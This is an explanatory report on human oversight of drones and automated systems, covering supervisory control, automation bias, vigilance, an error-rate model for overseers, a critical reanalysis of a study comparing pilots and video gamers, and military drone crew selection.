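# Human oversight of drones and other autonomous systems: who checks the machine, and how well

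## What a human overseer is for

Uncrewed aircraft, or drones, have no pilot on board. They range from small electric rotorcraft that photograph buildings to large jets that fly long missions at high altitude. Many hold a course, avoid forbidden areas and land without anyone touching a control, but most still fly with a person assigned to them. That person's work is called human oversight. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, define it as a deliberate activity in which one or more people monitor a system and intervene when they see a need, in order to reduce the risks of using it. They judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely or less severe.

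A remotely piloted aircraft flies itself partly because its pilot is somewhere else. Hobbs reports in *Remotely Piloted Aircraft Systems* that a command sent from a nearby ground antenna takes about a tenth of a second to reach the aircraft, and the picture of what the aircraft did takes about as long to come back. Through a satellite, the round trip can take a second or more. Even delays shorter than a tenth of a second make people worse at following a moving target, so an aircraft that needed constant steering would be hard to fly by satellite. It also could not survive a break in the link. Virtually all remotely piloted aircraft therefore carry some automation, and the pilot supervises it.

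### Forms of control

If the software on a drone inspecting a pipeline proposes each turn and waits for a person to approve it, that person is in the loop. If the software makes the turns unprompted while a person watches a map and can override any of them, the person is on the loop. If the drone completes the inspection, lands and only then sends a report, the person is out of the loop. Pilots also use "in the loop" for flying the aircraft by hand from the ground. In Marchbank's *The unseen hand*, the airline first officer and drone pilot Mitchell Bannink puts most civilian drone flying at the in-the-loop stage, "one or 2 steps into the journey" towards the others.

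Supervisory control is the broader term for setting goals for an automatic system, watching it and stepping in when needed. On the pipeline flight, the supervisor enters the route, watches fuel and weather, and orders an early return if a storm moves in. The review *Human Factors, Competencies, and System Interaction in Remotely Piloted Aircraft Systems* (2026) describes a typical division of labour in which the automation controls the aircraft, avoids collisions and keeps to the flight plan, while the person plans, authorises and monitors the flight and weighs risks. The two share the job of getting the aircraft back.

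One flight can involve several of these forms. At a workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Man vs. Machine or Man + Machine?* (2018), the engineering professor Mary Cummings warned that students who hear of "level five" automation try to design a level-five machine, when the level applies to a task or a phase of flight. The pipeline drone may land itself without anyone intervening but still need a person's approval before it descends for a closer look at a leak.

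### Reasons for keeping a person

The plainest reason for having a human overseer is legal. Aviation law puts a pilot in command of each flight, and regulators have applied the same principle to aircraft with nobody aboard. Hobbs reports that the US Federal Aviation Administration said in 2013 that each drone sharing civil airspace with other traffic would need a pilot controlling only that aircraft, and that it would not permit autonomous operations. *Human performance considerations for Remotely Piloted Aircraft Systems (RPAS)* (Shively, Hobbs and colleagues, 2015), a paper for the drone panel of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), defines the remote pilot-in-command as the pilot whom the operating company puts in command and who is "charged with the safe conduct of a flight". When ICAO adopted its standards for international drone flights, it announced that the companies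 operating those flights would also need a certificate much like an airline's. The standards became applicable on 26 November 2026, according to the timetable in ICAO's *Paving the way for safe and efficient remotely piloted aircraft systems*.

A legal duty to have a person there shows what lawmakers wanted, but it isn't evidence that the person makes the flight safer. Shively and colleagues started by assuming a person in command and set aside fully autonomous flight without examining it. Lawmakers can also change the duty, and a proposed US rule for routine flights beyond the pilot's sight was still under federal review on 3 December 2026 (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*).

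Engineers more often say that a human is needed for events the designers did not foresee. Cummings ranked tasks by whether they call for skills, rules, knowledge or expertise. A computer with good sensors can take over skill-based tasks quite easily, while tasks that need expertise under high uncertainty are the hardest to automate. Her example of automation's weakness was a vision system that read a stop sign as a speed-limit sign after someone stuck a few pieces of tape on it. In focus groups that Hobbs ran with two colleagues, pilots described the kind of recovery this argument relies on. One saw on a traffic display that another aircraft was closing in and asked air traffic control about it. The controllers had no information, so the crew found the aircraft by turning the drone's camera, and the pilot manoeuvred out of its way. The other aircraft's pilot was on a different radio frequency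 and had noticed nothing.

Such recollections show that recoveries happen, but not how often, and nobody counted the times a pilot made matters worse. The argument also has a weakness, because an event that surprised the designers will probably surprise the supervisor too, who has had no practice handling it. In a small experiment that Cummings described, supervisory control helped under normal conditions. It could slow things down once a simulated accident raised the uncertainty, though it did no worse than manual control.

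The failure of sensors and radio links seems to be a third reason to keep a person in reserve, but it is a weaker reason for links, because a broken link cuts that person off. Hobbs divides a lost link into three stages. At first the aircraft continues with the last command while a timer runs. If the link is still down when the timer runs out, the software starts a pre-programmed procedure, such as climbing to regain the signal or flying to a set position. When the link returns, the pilot takes over again. The pilot therefore helps mostly beforehand, by keeping the procedure up to date, sometimes as often as every ten minutes. One crew failed to do this, and for part of the flight a lost link would have sent their aircraft into terrain. The next crew found the mistake when they took over. People also break links themselves, by flying behind a hill, choosing the wrong frequency or letting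 a screen lock shut them out. One pilot's aircraft kept wasting fuel by turning for home at each interruption, so the pilot set the timer to just short of the length of the whole mission.

Whether to fire a weapon at something is a moral and legal judgement, and many people hold that a human should make it even if a machine would make fewer mistakes. This demand is known as meaningful human control. But judgement needs time and evidence. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, concluded from research on industrial plants and flight decks that people can be impressive problem solvers when they aren't under time pressure, but are less effective when they are. A crew with only a few seconds and the information the machine displays can approve or refuse, but has very little evidence on which to base the decision.

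The last reason is that someone must be answerable. Bainbridge observed that the public will not accept high-risk systems with no human component, however efficient the machine is. Gaube and colleagues give the best reply. They say the most critical failing of badly designed oversight is that it can make people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the power to prevent it, which creates an illusion of control. That seems right, and it considerably weakens this reason for having an overseer. It is fair to hold overseers answerable for an accident they could have stopped, but if nobody in their position could have stopped it, the arrangement only supplies someone to blame.

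### When the pilot leaves the aircraft

A pilot on board can hear hail on the fuselage, smell smoke and feel turbulence, while a remote pilot relies on screens. Even a camera on the aircraft may give only what Hobbs calls a "soda straw" picture. One remote pilot was apparently unaware, shortly before a crash, that the aircraft was upside down. Another discovered a stuck throttle only after the aircraft had climbed 300 feet past its intended altitude. The pilot said that on board you feel the aircraft level off. The ground station had digital gauges, but because of the delay in the link, the pilot couldn't tell at once whether the aircraft was still climbing or the readings were late.

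Shively and colleagues note that airline pilots make errors fairly often, but that crews quickly notice and correct most of them. They suspect that distance from the aircraft makes this self-correction harder. Poor control stations add to the difficulty. Controllers routinely ask pilots to make their aircraft stand out on the radar screen. A pilot in a cockpit can do this in one step, but the pilot of one NASA drone needed seven, using a trackball and menus. Another drone pilot, hurrying to lower the landing gear, shut down the engine by mistake because the two switches were side by side.

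Remote flying also allows crews to hand over an aircraft in mid-flight to another console, including one on another continent. Each handover carries a risk that the controls at the two consoles are set differently. During one transfer on the ground, the receiving station had the power at 80% and the parking brake off, and the aircraft jumped its chocks.

Being out of danger may also affect a remote pilot's decisions, for better or worse. A pilot with no life on board to save can choose to crash the aircraft where it will hurt nobody, and NASA picked out more than 280 emergency landing sites in advance for its wildfire-monitoring flights. But *Human Factors, Competencies, and System Interaction in Remotely Piloted Aircraft Systems* cites a concern from earlier research that pilots who are not at risk themselves may fly more aggressively. Hobbs treats the effect on decisions as an open question.

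Drones had a poor accident record when Hobbs wrote. In 2015 the US Air Force lost its MQ-9 drones in accidents at a rate of 4.0 per 100,000 flying hours, against 0.41 for its crewed aircraft. The tenfold gap partly reflects the drones' uncertified components and fewer back-up systems, not just their pilots' distance from the aircraft. But Hobbs expects a well-designed traffic display to give remote pilots a better awareness of nearby aircraft than a cockpit window does.

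### Watching a machine that is usually right

Apart from distance, which is particular to drones, the difficulties of oversight affect anyone who supervises a reliable machine. They include what psychologists call automation bias and complacency. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of looking for evidence oneself. It causes errors of omission, when a person fails to act because no warning came, and errors of commission, when a person follows a wrong recommendation. Complacency is checking a machine less carefully when it seems to be working, and it appears when other tasks compete for attention. The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) found that both affect experts as well as beginners. Simple practice did not overcome complacency, and neither training nor instructions prevented automation bias.

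People get worse at detecting rare events the longer they watch for them, a decline called the vigilance decrement. In 1943 the British authorities commissioned Norman Mackworth to find out why airborne radar operators were missing German submarines (*Understanding vigilance and its decrement*). His laboratory studies showed a robust fall in detections after the first half hour. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) reports that a half-hour break, a telephone call or feedback on performance reduced or eliminated the fall, while urging people to be especially attentive had no effect.

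Researchers still disagree about what declines. Signal detection theory, a statistical account of how people tell a signal from its background, distinguishes sensitivity from criterion. Sensitivity, written d′, is how well the watcher can tell targets from everything else, measured as the distance in standard deviations between the two distributions of evidence. The criterion is how much evidence the watcher demands before reporting a target. In 1963, Broadbent and Gregory found that watchers became more reluctant to report but lost no sensitivity, while J. Mackworth and Taylor found that sensitivity fell. A third suggestion that year was that people simply stop attending to the display. Klein and Feltmate report that the evidence for falling sensitivity has recently been challenged, partly because so many of the studies recorded few false alarms. The answer matters for control room design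 because a watcher who sees the fault but hesitates needs a lower threshold for reporting it, which will bring more false alarms, while one who has stopped looking needs an alarm or a break.

Bainbridge had already described the consequences for industry in 1983. She argued that designers regard the human operator as unreliable and try to remove the operator from the system. They automate what they know how to automate, which leaves the operator with an arbitrary collection of tasks, chiefly monitoring the automation and taking over when it fails.

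Taking over requires skill and knowledge, and both fade without use. A formerly expert operator who has spent months watching may control the plant like a novice when something goes wrong and the job calls for more than average skill. Operators also need to know what the plant is currently doing, which takes time to learn. Those who controlled plants by hand would come in a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for the process. Someone who has to take over in seconds acts on minimal information. Bainbridge added that the first generation of supervisors could draw on skills from their years of manual work, but later generations would not have those skills.

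People also struggle to monitor automated systems. If they cannot watch an uneventful display effectively for more than about half an hour, the system needs an automatic alarm, and then someone has to notice when the alarm fails. A written log does not solve this, because operators can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Worse, the company asks the operator to check a computer that it installed because the computer does the job better. The operator cannot follow the calculation in real time and can only judge whether the result looks acceptable. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task", because if the company automated the decision on the grounds that human judgement was inadequate, it is unclear by what standard a human should judge the result.

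She proposed that operators control the process by hand for part of each shift, or practise on simulators. She also wanted automatic systems to fail obviously, because a controller that compensates for a growing fault hides it until it is too late. Failures that unfold within seconds need a reliable automatic response, she argued, and if engineers could not provide one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, the plant should not exist. Operators still need training, and those who run the most successful systems may need the most, because they get the least practice. In *The ironies of 'human factors'*, Hollnagel and Dekker (2024) apply her idea to her own discipline. They argue that its standard remedies, including training and procedures, can also enlarge the problem they are meant to solve.

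The argument seems too strong in calling oversight an "impossible task". An overseer who is not better than the machine overall can still be useful by recognising some of its mistakes and otherwise leaving it alone. How much restraint this requires can be calculated.

### The error rate of an overseen machine

Suppose a machine acts wrongly in a share p of cases. The overseer notices and corrects a share h of those errors, the catch rate, which leaves p(1 − h). The machine's correct actions make up the remaining 1 − p, and the overseer wrongly overturns a share f of them, the false override rate. That adds (1 − p)f new errors. The error rate of the machine and the overseer together is

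E = p(1 − h) + (1 − p)f

If a machine errs in 1% of cases and an overseer catches 70% of its errors, the uncaught errors come to 0.3% of all cases. If the overseer also overturns 1% of the correct actions, that adds errors in another 0.99% of cases. The combined error rate, E, is then 1.29%, which is worse than the machine's 1% without an overseer. If the overseer overturns only 0.2% of the correct actions, E falls to about 0.5%, half the machine's own rate.

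The overseer adds as many errors as they remove when E equals p, which happens at f = ph/(1 − p), or 0.71% in this example. Even a catch rate of 100% would raise this limit on f only to 1.01%, because the machine takes ninety-nine correct actions for every error. The limit also falls as machines make fewer errors. The table keeps the catch rate at 70%.

| Machine's error rate (p) | Highest tolerable false override rate (f) | One wrongful override per |
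|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7.8% | 13 correct actions |
| 1% | 0.71% | 141 correct actions |
| 0.1% | 0.070% | 1,427 correct actions |
| 0.01% | 0.0070% | 14,284 correct actions |

The assumption that the catch rate stays constant is optimistic. Bainbridge argued that operators stop monitoring effectively once a machine has run acceptably for a long time, so a better machine may lower h while also reducing the tolerable f.

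An overseer also cannot choose h and f separately. Someone who intervenes more readily catches more errors but also overturns more correct actions, and their sensitivity, d′, determines the f that comes with each h. In J. Mackworth and Taylor's watching tasks, d′ was between 1.0 and 3.0. In the standard model, with two normal distributions of equal spread, an overseer with a d′ of 2 who intervenes often enough to catch 70% of the errors will overturn about 7% of the correct actions. If the machine errs 1% of the time, E is then about 7.2%, seven times the rate of the machine alone. If the same person intervenes only when very sure, overturning 0.1% of correct actions, they catch about 14% of the errors and E is 0.96%, slightly below the machine's 1%.

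All this assumes that a missed error and a wrongful override are equally harmful, which is often false. If a missed error is k times as harmful, the tolerable f rises k-fold. *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation* (2025) gives a case where k could be very large, because a false alarm may only brake the train and delay it, while a miss can leave a person in its path. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) measures this tradeoff for language models that check other systems' work. In a batch of 1,000 items, half of them flawed, giving the checking model a detailed record of how the work was done cut its misses from 1.4% to zero but raised its false alarms from 39% to 60%. Total errors rose from 202 to 300, so the detailed record was worth using only if a miss was at least about fifteen times as harmful as a false alarm. For aircraft, the difference in harm may be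 much smaller, because a wrongful override can also cause a crash.

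## Pilots and video game players supervising a simulated cargo drone

An overseer who intervenes only when very sure can slightly improve on a good machine, provided they are more likely to be right when they are sure. *Unmanned aerial systems (UAS) operators' accuracy and confidence of decisions* (Wheatcroft, Jump and colleagues, 2017) tested whether confidence goes with accuracy in people supervising a drone. The researchers showed 60 people a simulated cargo flight and stopped it 21 times to ask what should happen next and how confident each person was in the answer.

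The researchers included video game players because drone operations had grown faster than the supply of trained pilots, and the US Air Force had started training people with little or no flying experience. A ground control station also resembles a video game, in which the player pursues a goal with limited information from screens and hand controls. Video game players might even have an advantage over pilots, because they have never learned to rely on engine noise and vibration, which a remote operator can't hear or feel.

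### The flight and the people watching it

The researchers recruited four groups of 15 people. The professional pilots held an airline transport licence or an instructor rating, or flew for the military. The private pilots came from flying clubs in north-west England. The researchers recruited the gamers through the university, along with a control group of people who had neither flown nor played video games. The researchers did not recruit a group of working drone operators.

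The participants watched a recording of a simulated 33-minute flight from Liverpool to Blackpool, made with a flight model of a small training aircraft and the display software of a commercial flight simulator. The simulated drone's software could plan the route and make some of the larger decisions itself. Four displays showed the view from a forward camera, a moving map with the planned route, the six basic flight instruments, and a panel with the fuel, control surface positions and state of communications with air traffic control. Some messages on the panel were red if they required immediate action, orange if the participant should prepare to act, or green if no action was needed.

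Each of the seven phases of the flight, from taxiing to landing, contained three events, one at each of three levels of danger, for a total of 21 decisions. At each event, the researchers paused the recording and gave participants 45 seconds to pick one of three options. Two of the options were always to leave the software in control and to fly the aircraft by hand. Participants then rated their confidence in the choice from 1 (not at all) to 10 (extremely). Two expert drone pilots had verified the best answer to each event beforehand and agreed on every one.

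Up to 20 people took part at a time. They sat apart in front of a projector and were not allowed to confer. Beforehand, they read a briefing on the flight's goals and the aircraft's limits and practised on a short flight.

### Accuracy and confidence

The table gives the average results for each group. The confidence column divides the published totals by 21.

| Group | Correct answers (of 21) | Correct at high danger (of 7) | Confidence per decision (1 to 10) |
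|---|---|---|---|
| Professional pilots | 15.67 | 4.67 | 8.6 |
| Private pilots | 15.20 | 4.33 | 7.6 |
| Gamers | 14.80 | 4.13 | 8.2 |
| Controls | 13.47 | 4.13 | 7.0 |

Someone guessing at random would get about seven right, so all four groups did much better than chance. The differences in accuracy between the groups were not statistically significant (p = 0.240). If the groups did not differ, chance would produce differences at least this large about 24% of the time, and psychologists usually require less than 5%. The gamers got slightly fewer decisions right than either group of pilots, although The London Economic reported that the gamers had outperformed qualified pilots.

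The groups may have differed in skill even though the study found no significant difference, because averages from groups of 15 are imprecise. A 95% confidence interval calculated from the published averages and spreads runs from the professionals scoring 0.2 fewer correct answers than the controls to scoring 4.6 more. Compared with the gamers, the interval runs from 0.9 fewer to 2.6 more. Flying experience could therefore add several correct decisions in a flight like this one or make no difference.

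Danger had a clearer effect. On average, people got 5.10 of the seven low-danger decisions right, 5.33 of the medium-danger ones and 4.32 of the high-danger ones. They got 38% of the high-danger decisions wrong, and even the professional pilots got a third of them wrong. Wheatcroft and colleagues used danger to make decisions harder, but each level consisted of different events, so the high-danger events may simply have had less obvious answers.

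Confidence also fell with danger, but only from 8.1 per decision at low danger to 7.5 at high danger. It differed more clearly between the groups than accuracy did. The professional pilots and the gamers were both significantly more confident than the controls. The gamers were more confident than the private pilots and got slightly fewer answers right, but neither difference was significant.

Across all 60 people, those with higher total confidence tended to get more answers right, but the correlation was only 0.27 on a scale from −1 to 1. Squaring the correlation gives the share of the variation in accuracy associated with confidence, which was about 7%. An employer would therefore learn very little about which applicants make good decisions from how sure they sound.

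Wheatcroft and colleagues counted only right answers and did not separate missed interventions from unnecessary ones, so these results do not provide a catch rate or a false override rate. They suggest that danger might push people towards either mistake, and say this needs further investigation.

### Personality and confidence

Before the flight, the participants filled in questionnaires on their personality and on how they handle decisions and ambiguity. None of the scores was significantly related to accuracy, but two were related to confidence. Participants were less confident if they scored higher on neuroticism, the tendency towards anxiety and emotional instability (r = −0.415), and more confident if they scored higher on conscientiousness (r = 0.374).

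Wheatcroft and colleagues conclude that drone supervisors should be low in neuroticism and high in conscientiousness. Their evidence suggests that selecting for these traits would make supervisors more confident but not more accurate. Wheatcroft defended the idea in Air & Space Magazine's *Do Gamers Make Better Drone Operators Than Pilots?*, arguing that people with very low neuroticism can face stressful situations much better. That may well be true in a real emergency, but the experiment did not put participants in one.

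The link between neuroticism and confidence may also partly reflect differences between the groups. The professional pilots were the most confident group and had the lowest neuroticism (an average score of 15.40, against 23.20 for the controls). If their training made them confident, the correlation across all 60 people would appear even without any effect of neuroticism on confidence.

A weaker result was that confidence tracked accuracy somewhat more closely in people who were more comfortable with ambiguity (r = −0.300, p = 0.019, where a higher score means less tolerance). Nine questionnaire scores and three outcomes give 27 correlations, and one or two of those would probably pass the usual threshold by chance. This could plausibly be one of them.

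### How confidence can track accuracy

The most useful idea in the experiment is a measure that Wheatcroft and colleagues call the within-subjects confidence-accuracy relationship. For each person, it is the correlation between their confidence in each decision and whether that decision was right. It is high when someone is sure of their right answers and doubtful about their wrong ones.

Suppose three supervisors each make six decisions and get four right. They all give the same six confidence ratings, 9, 9, 8, 8, 5 and 3, which average 7. They differ only in which decisions they are sure about.

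| Supervisor | Ratings when right | Ratings when wrong | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9, 9, 8, 8 | 5, 3 | 0.95 |
| B | 9, 8, 8, 3 | 9, 5 | 0 |
| C | 8, 8, 5, 3 | 9, 9 | −0.63 |

The correlation comes from the formula

r = (C − W)/s × √(q(1 − q))

where C is the person's average confidence when right, W the average when wrong, s the standard deviation of all their ratings, and q the share of decisions they got right. For supervisor A, C is 8.5, W is 4, s is 2.24 and q is two thirds, which gives 0.95.

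The three are equally accurate and confident, but they are not equally useful. If the company has a colleague check every decision rated below 6, the colleague will look at both of A's mistakes, one of B's and none of C's. A rule that lets supervisors override the machine only when they are very sure would also work well for A, but it would let C act on exactly the decisions C gets wrong.

In Liverpool the average correlation between confidence and accuracy was 0.40 for low-danger decisions, 0.23 for medium and 0.07 for high. At high danger, people's confidence was almost unrelated to whether they were right. If that is true of real supervisors, asking them to intervene only when confident would prevent few of their mistakes when mistakes do the most harm.

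Part of the fall may come from the measure itself. In *A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition*, Rahnev (2025) tested 17 ways of measuring how well people judge their own decisions. This kind of correlation rose substantially when the task got easier, even though there is little reason to think people judge themselves better on easy tasks. The high-danger decisions in Liverpool were the hardest, so a lower correlation was to be expected. But difficulty does not explain the whole fall, because people got the most answers right at medium danger, where the correlation was lower than at low danger.

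### Were the gamers less overconfident?

The finding about the gamers was the one that attracted attention. In the University of Liverpool's press release for the experiment, *Do Video Game Players make the best unmanned pilots?*, Wheatcroft said that "video game players were less overconfident in their decision judgements". The claim is based on these average correlations.

| Group | Low danger | Medium danger | High danger | All 21 decisions |
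|---|---|---|---|---|
| Professional pilots | 0.57 | 0.27 | 0.04 | 0.26 |
| Private pilots | 0.48 | 0.24 | 0.09 | 0.34 |
| Gamers | 0.21 | 0.22 | 0.27 | 0.30 |
| Controls | 0.34 | 0.19 | −0.10 | 0.23 |

The gamers' correlation stayed about the same as danger rose, while the other groups' correlations fell. The gamers had the lowest correlation at low danger and the highest at high danger, where theirs was 0.27, compared with 0.04 for the professional pilots. The private pilots did best over the whole flight.

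The effect of danger did not differ significantly between the groups (interaction p = 0.249), so the results do not support the claim that danger affects gamers differently. The overall difference between the groups was not significant either (p = 0.405). At high danger, the published averages and spreads give a 95% interval of about −0.09 to 0.55 for the gamers' advantage over the professionals, which includes zero. The gap between gamers and controls was wider, but picking the widest of several gaps after seeing the results makes chance findings likely.

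Each correlation at a single danger level also rests on only seven decisions. If people's confidence were unrelated to their accuracy, correlations from seven decisions would still vary around zero by chance, with a standard deviation of about 0.41. The published standard deviations within the groups are between 0.38 and 0.54 at each level, so chance could produce nearly all the differences between individuals at a given level. Even over all 21 decisions, the standard deviation expected from chance is about 0.22, and the observed one was 0.24.

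Rahnev found that scores from the odd-numbered and even-numbered decisions correlated at only 0.42 on average across the 17 measures with 50 decisions, and at 0.86 with 100. He recommends at least 100 decisions per person for studies of individual differences. His data came from tasks with two options instead of three, so these numbers apply only roughly here, but seven decisions are still far too few. The correlation Wheatcroft and colleagues used also cannot be calculated for a person who gets all seven decisions right, and they do not explain what they did in such cases.

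A more basic objection is that the correlation does not measure overconfidence. Suppose supervisor A adds one point to every rating. The average rises from 7 to 8 with no improvement in accuracy, but the correlation stays at 0.95. Overconfidence is a matter of bias, which Fleming and Lau (2014), in *How to measure metacognition*, define as how high a person's confidence is overall. They distinguish bias from sensitivity, which is how well a person's confidence separates their right answers from their wrong ones.

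Calibration usually means a good match between overall confidence and accuracy. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) gives the standard example of a perfectly calibrated person, who reports 70% confidence across a set of judgements and gets about 70% of them right. In *Metacognition and metacognitive monitoring in aging*, Pournaghdali, Cheng and colleagues (2026) describe someone with perfect calibration but poor sensitivity, who correctly expects to get 75% of the answers in a memory test right but is mistaken about which ones.

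Wheatcroft and colleagues use "overconfidence" differently, to mean confidence that does not rise with accuracy. The press release does not explain this. In the ordinary sense of the word, the published averages suggest the opposite, that the gamers were the most overconfident group at high danger. If a rating of 8 stands for 80%, they were 78% confident and 59% correct, a gap of 19 percentage points. The gap was 15 points for the professional pilots, 11 for the private pilots and 8 for the controls.

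This comparison is rough, because nobody told the participants that the scale stood for percentages. The sizes of the gaps change if a rating of 1 is taken to mean 0%, or 33% (the score expected from guessing), but in both cases the gamers still have the largest gap at high danger. The differences are small, and testing them would require each person's answers, so they do not establish that gamers are more overconfident than pilots, though they leave no good reason to think that gamers are less so.

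A better experiment could use meta-d′, which Fleming and Lau recommend. It measures how well a person's confidence separates their right answers from their wrong ones, in the same units as d′, which measures how well they tell targets from everything else. Dividing meta-d′ by d′ shows how efficiently people judge their own decisions. A ratio of 0.7 means that 30% of the evidence available for the decision is lost when the person judges it. The ratio is much less affected by task difficulty than a plain correlation is, but it requires many more decisions than a 33-minute flight can supply.

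Wheatcroft was more cautious in her interview with Air & Space Magazine than in the press release. She stressed that the research was not conclusive and said only that gamers "could have a good skill set for this task". That fairly reflects the accuracy results, in which people without a pilot's licence did reasonably well after a briefing and a short practice flight.

### Confidence in the software

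The press release also reported that all groups were more confident in decisions controlled by the drone's software than in decisions to intervene. Wheatcroft and colleagues give average confidence as 38.34 for automatic decisions and 16.34 for manual ones, and suggest that this supports the existence of automation bias. However, neither figure can be an average rating, because the highest possible rating was 10.

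The published confidence figures for manual and automatic decisions are sums. For the professional pilots at low danger, the figures are 19.20 for manual decisions and 43.60 for automatic ones, which add up to 62.80, the group's total confidence for all seven low-danger decisions. The figures add up in the same way for every group at low and high danger, except that the gamers' figures at low danger fall 0.66 short. The automatic figure could therefore be larger just because there were more automatic decisions.

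Wheatcroft and colleagues don't state how many decisions were manual and how many were automatic, but each decision can contribute at most 10 points. The professionals' 19.20 therefore requires at least two manual decisions, and their 43.60 requires at least five automatic ones. Since there were seven decisions per level, the split must have been two and five if it was the same for everyone.

Dividing by these numbers gives an average confidence of about 8.2 for manual decisions and 7.7 for automatic ones, which slightly reverses the reported preference for the software. The next table repeats this calculation for each group, using the published tables rather than the participants' answers.

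| Group | Manual, low danger | Automatic, low danger | Manual, high danger | Automatic, high danger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Professional pilots | 9.6 | 8.7 | 8.7 | 8.0 |
| Private pilots | 8.4 | 7.6 | 7.2 | 7.3 |
| Gamers | 9.2 | 8.1 | 7.8 | 7.8 |
| Controls | 7.2 | 6.9 | 6.0 | 7.0 |
| Everyone | 8.6 | 7.8 | 7.4 | 7.5 |

At low danger, people were more confident in the manual decisions than in the automatic ones. This difference is significant in a per-decision comparison calculated from the published test results (t is about 5.2, where about 2 would be enough). At high danger there was practically no difference (t is about 0.3). Higher danger reduced confidence in manual decisions by more than a point, and in automatic ones by about a third of a point. The controls were the only group with clearly more confidence in the automatic decisions, and only at high danger.

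One published figure also seems slightly wrong. The overall value of 16.34 for manual decisions should be the average of 17.20 at low danger and 14.87 at high danger, which is 16.04. The correction lowers confidence per manual decision from 8.2 to 8.0, still above the 7.7 for automatic decisions.

"Manual" also probably does not refer to what the participants chose. If it did, some people would have intervened more often than others, and each extra intervention would have added up to ten points to their manual total. Yet the professional pilots' manual totals at low danger had a standard deviation of only 1.15, which would have roughly doubled if a single pilot had intervened one time more or fewer than the rest. The researchers more likely labelled two events at each danger level as manual, perhaps because the experts' best answer was to intervene, and counted everyone's ratings for those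 events.

In that case the comparison is between kinds of event, and neither the original nor the corrected figures show how people felt about their own decisions to take over. People may have rated the manual events higher at low danger because the right answer was more obvious. These numbers do not add to the evidence for automation bias, though plenty of other research supports it.

### Limits of the experiment

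The groups were small and differed in age as well as in flying and gaming experience. The gamers were 21.7 years old on average, compared with 45.1 for the private pilots, 46 for the professionals and 39.4 for the controls. Age could therefore explain any difference between gamers and pilots. There is no simple way to correct for this, because Pournaghdali and colleagues found mixed results, which depended on the kind of task, on whether older adults are worse at judging their own answers. Men made up 51 of the 60 participants.

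The gamers may also have been unusual. According to Air & Space Magazine, they had flight simulation experience, which the published paper does not mention. If so, some may already have known the instruments and procedures, and their results would not apply to people who play other kinds of games.

An answer counted as correct if it matched the judgement of two experts. The experts' agreement makes the scoring consistent, but nobody flew the alternatives to test whether the preferred option was safer. Professional pilots may also have scored slightly higher because they shared the experts' training and habits, even if those habits do not suit a drone.

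The flight was a recording that continued in the same way whatever the participants decided, so a wrong answer did not make later situations worse. The participants also knew that no aircraft was at risk. Wheatcroft and colleagues suggest telling one group in a future experiment that it is monitoring a real drone, and measuring how long people take to decide.

The pauses removed another large part of the job. Whenever the picture froze, participants knew they had to make a decision, and they had 45 seconds to choose from a short list of options. The supervisor of a real cargo flight must notice that something has gone wrong, perhaps after hours without a problem, and then think of the options while the aircraft keeps moving.

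## Selecting drone crews by aptitude and personality

If tests could identify people who stay alert through hours of routine flight and then make good decisions, employers could improve oversight by hiring them. Most research on choosing drone pilots comes from the armed forces, and the US Air Force has checked its tests against the results of several groups of trainees.

The US Air Force's first drone pilots had already flown crewed aircraft. According to Carretta and King (2015), in *Personnel Selection Influences on Remotely Piloted Aircraft Human-System Integration*, the Air Force assumed that such pilots would manage after some training on the particular drone, and it set no selection requirements for drone work. This mostly worked, but demand for drones kept growing, and every pilot who moved to a ground station left one fewer for crewed aircraft. In 2009 the Air Force therefore opened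 a course, Undergraduate RPA (remotely piloted aircraft) Training, for officers who had never flown. Air & Space Magazine reports that a shortage of trained operators later led it to train enlisted airmen as well.

### What commanders and crews wanted

The Predator and the Reaper, the Air Force's main armed drones at the time, each had a ground crew of three. A pilot controlled the aircraft, a sensor operator ran the cameras and targeting equipment, and an intelligence coordinator passed on information. *Psychological Attributes Critical to the Performance of MQ-1 Predator and MQ-9 Reaper U.S. Air Force Sensor Operators* (Chappelle, McDonald and King, 2010) describes how the sensor operator searches video and radar images, tells valid targets from invalid ones, guides weapons with a laser and assesses the damage afterwards. The operator watches several screens while listening to the crew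 and to commanders. Some missions involve watching one target for days or weeks, which would be too tedious for a crew on board to do well. Crews on the ground can take turns, but each still has to keep watching throughout its shift.

*Important and Critical Psychological Attributes of USAF MQ-1 Predator and MQ-9 Reaper* (Chappelle, McDonald and McMillan, 2011) is based on interviews with 82 commanders, pilots, sensor operators, intelligence coordinators and instructors about what the pilot's job requires. The interviewees wanted pilots who process information quickly and accurately, divide their attention between sights and sounds, reason about space and react fast. They also wanted pilots to be composed, resilient, conscientious, decisive, adaptable and good at working in a team. They listed humility, a wish to save lives and a sense of duty as an officer as well.

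Almost any employer would like to hire such a person, which is a weakness of asking experts what matters. In a later, slightly more selective exercise described by Carretta and King, experts from the Air Force, Army and Navy rated 115 skills, abilities and other characteristics and judged 78 of them at least moderately important. Existing military tests covered 57 of the 78. The experts rated vigilance among the most important characteristics and recommended developing a new test for it. The armed forces were therefore choosing people for long periods of watching without an adequate measure of their vigilance.

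### How well the tests predict training results

The Air Force used the same aptitude requirements for drone trainees as for pilots of crewed aircraft. Applicants took the Air Force Officer Qualifying Test, which yields a pilot score, and the Test of Basic Aviation Skills. The Pilot Candidate Selection Method (PCSM) combined measures of thinking ability, coordination, aviation knowledge and flying experience into a single score. Applicants also took personality tests as part of a medical examination, but a psychologist used these to look for disqualifying conditions, not to rank applicants.

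*Predictive validity of pilot selection instruments for remotely piloted aircraft training outcome* (Carretta, 2013) compared the scores of 139 drone trainees with whether they passed the course. The pilot score correlated with passing at 0.378 and the PCSM score at 0.480. The 95% confidence interval for the PCSM correlation runs from about 0.34 to 0.60, so the score clearly had some predictive value. It was associated with about 23% of the variation in results. Selection methods predict training results about as well elsewhere in aviation. In *Predicting Commercial Pilot Training Performance*, a study of civilian trainees, tests and interview ratings together explained 19% of the variation in how many extra flying hours people needed.

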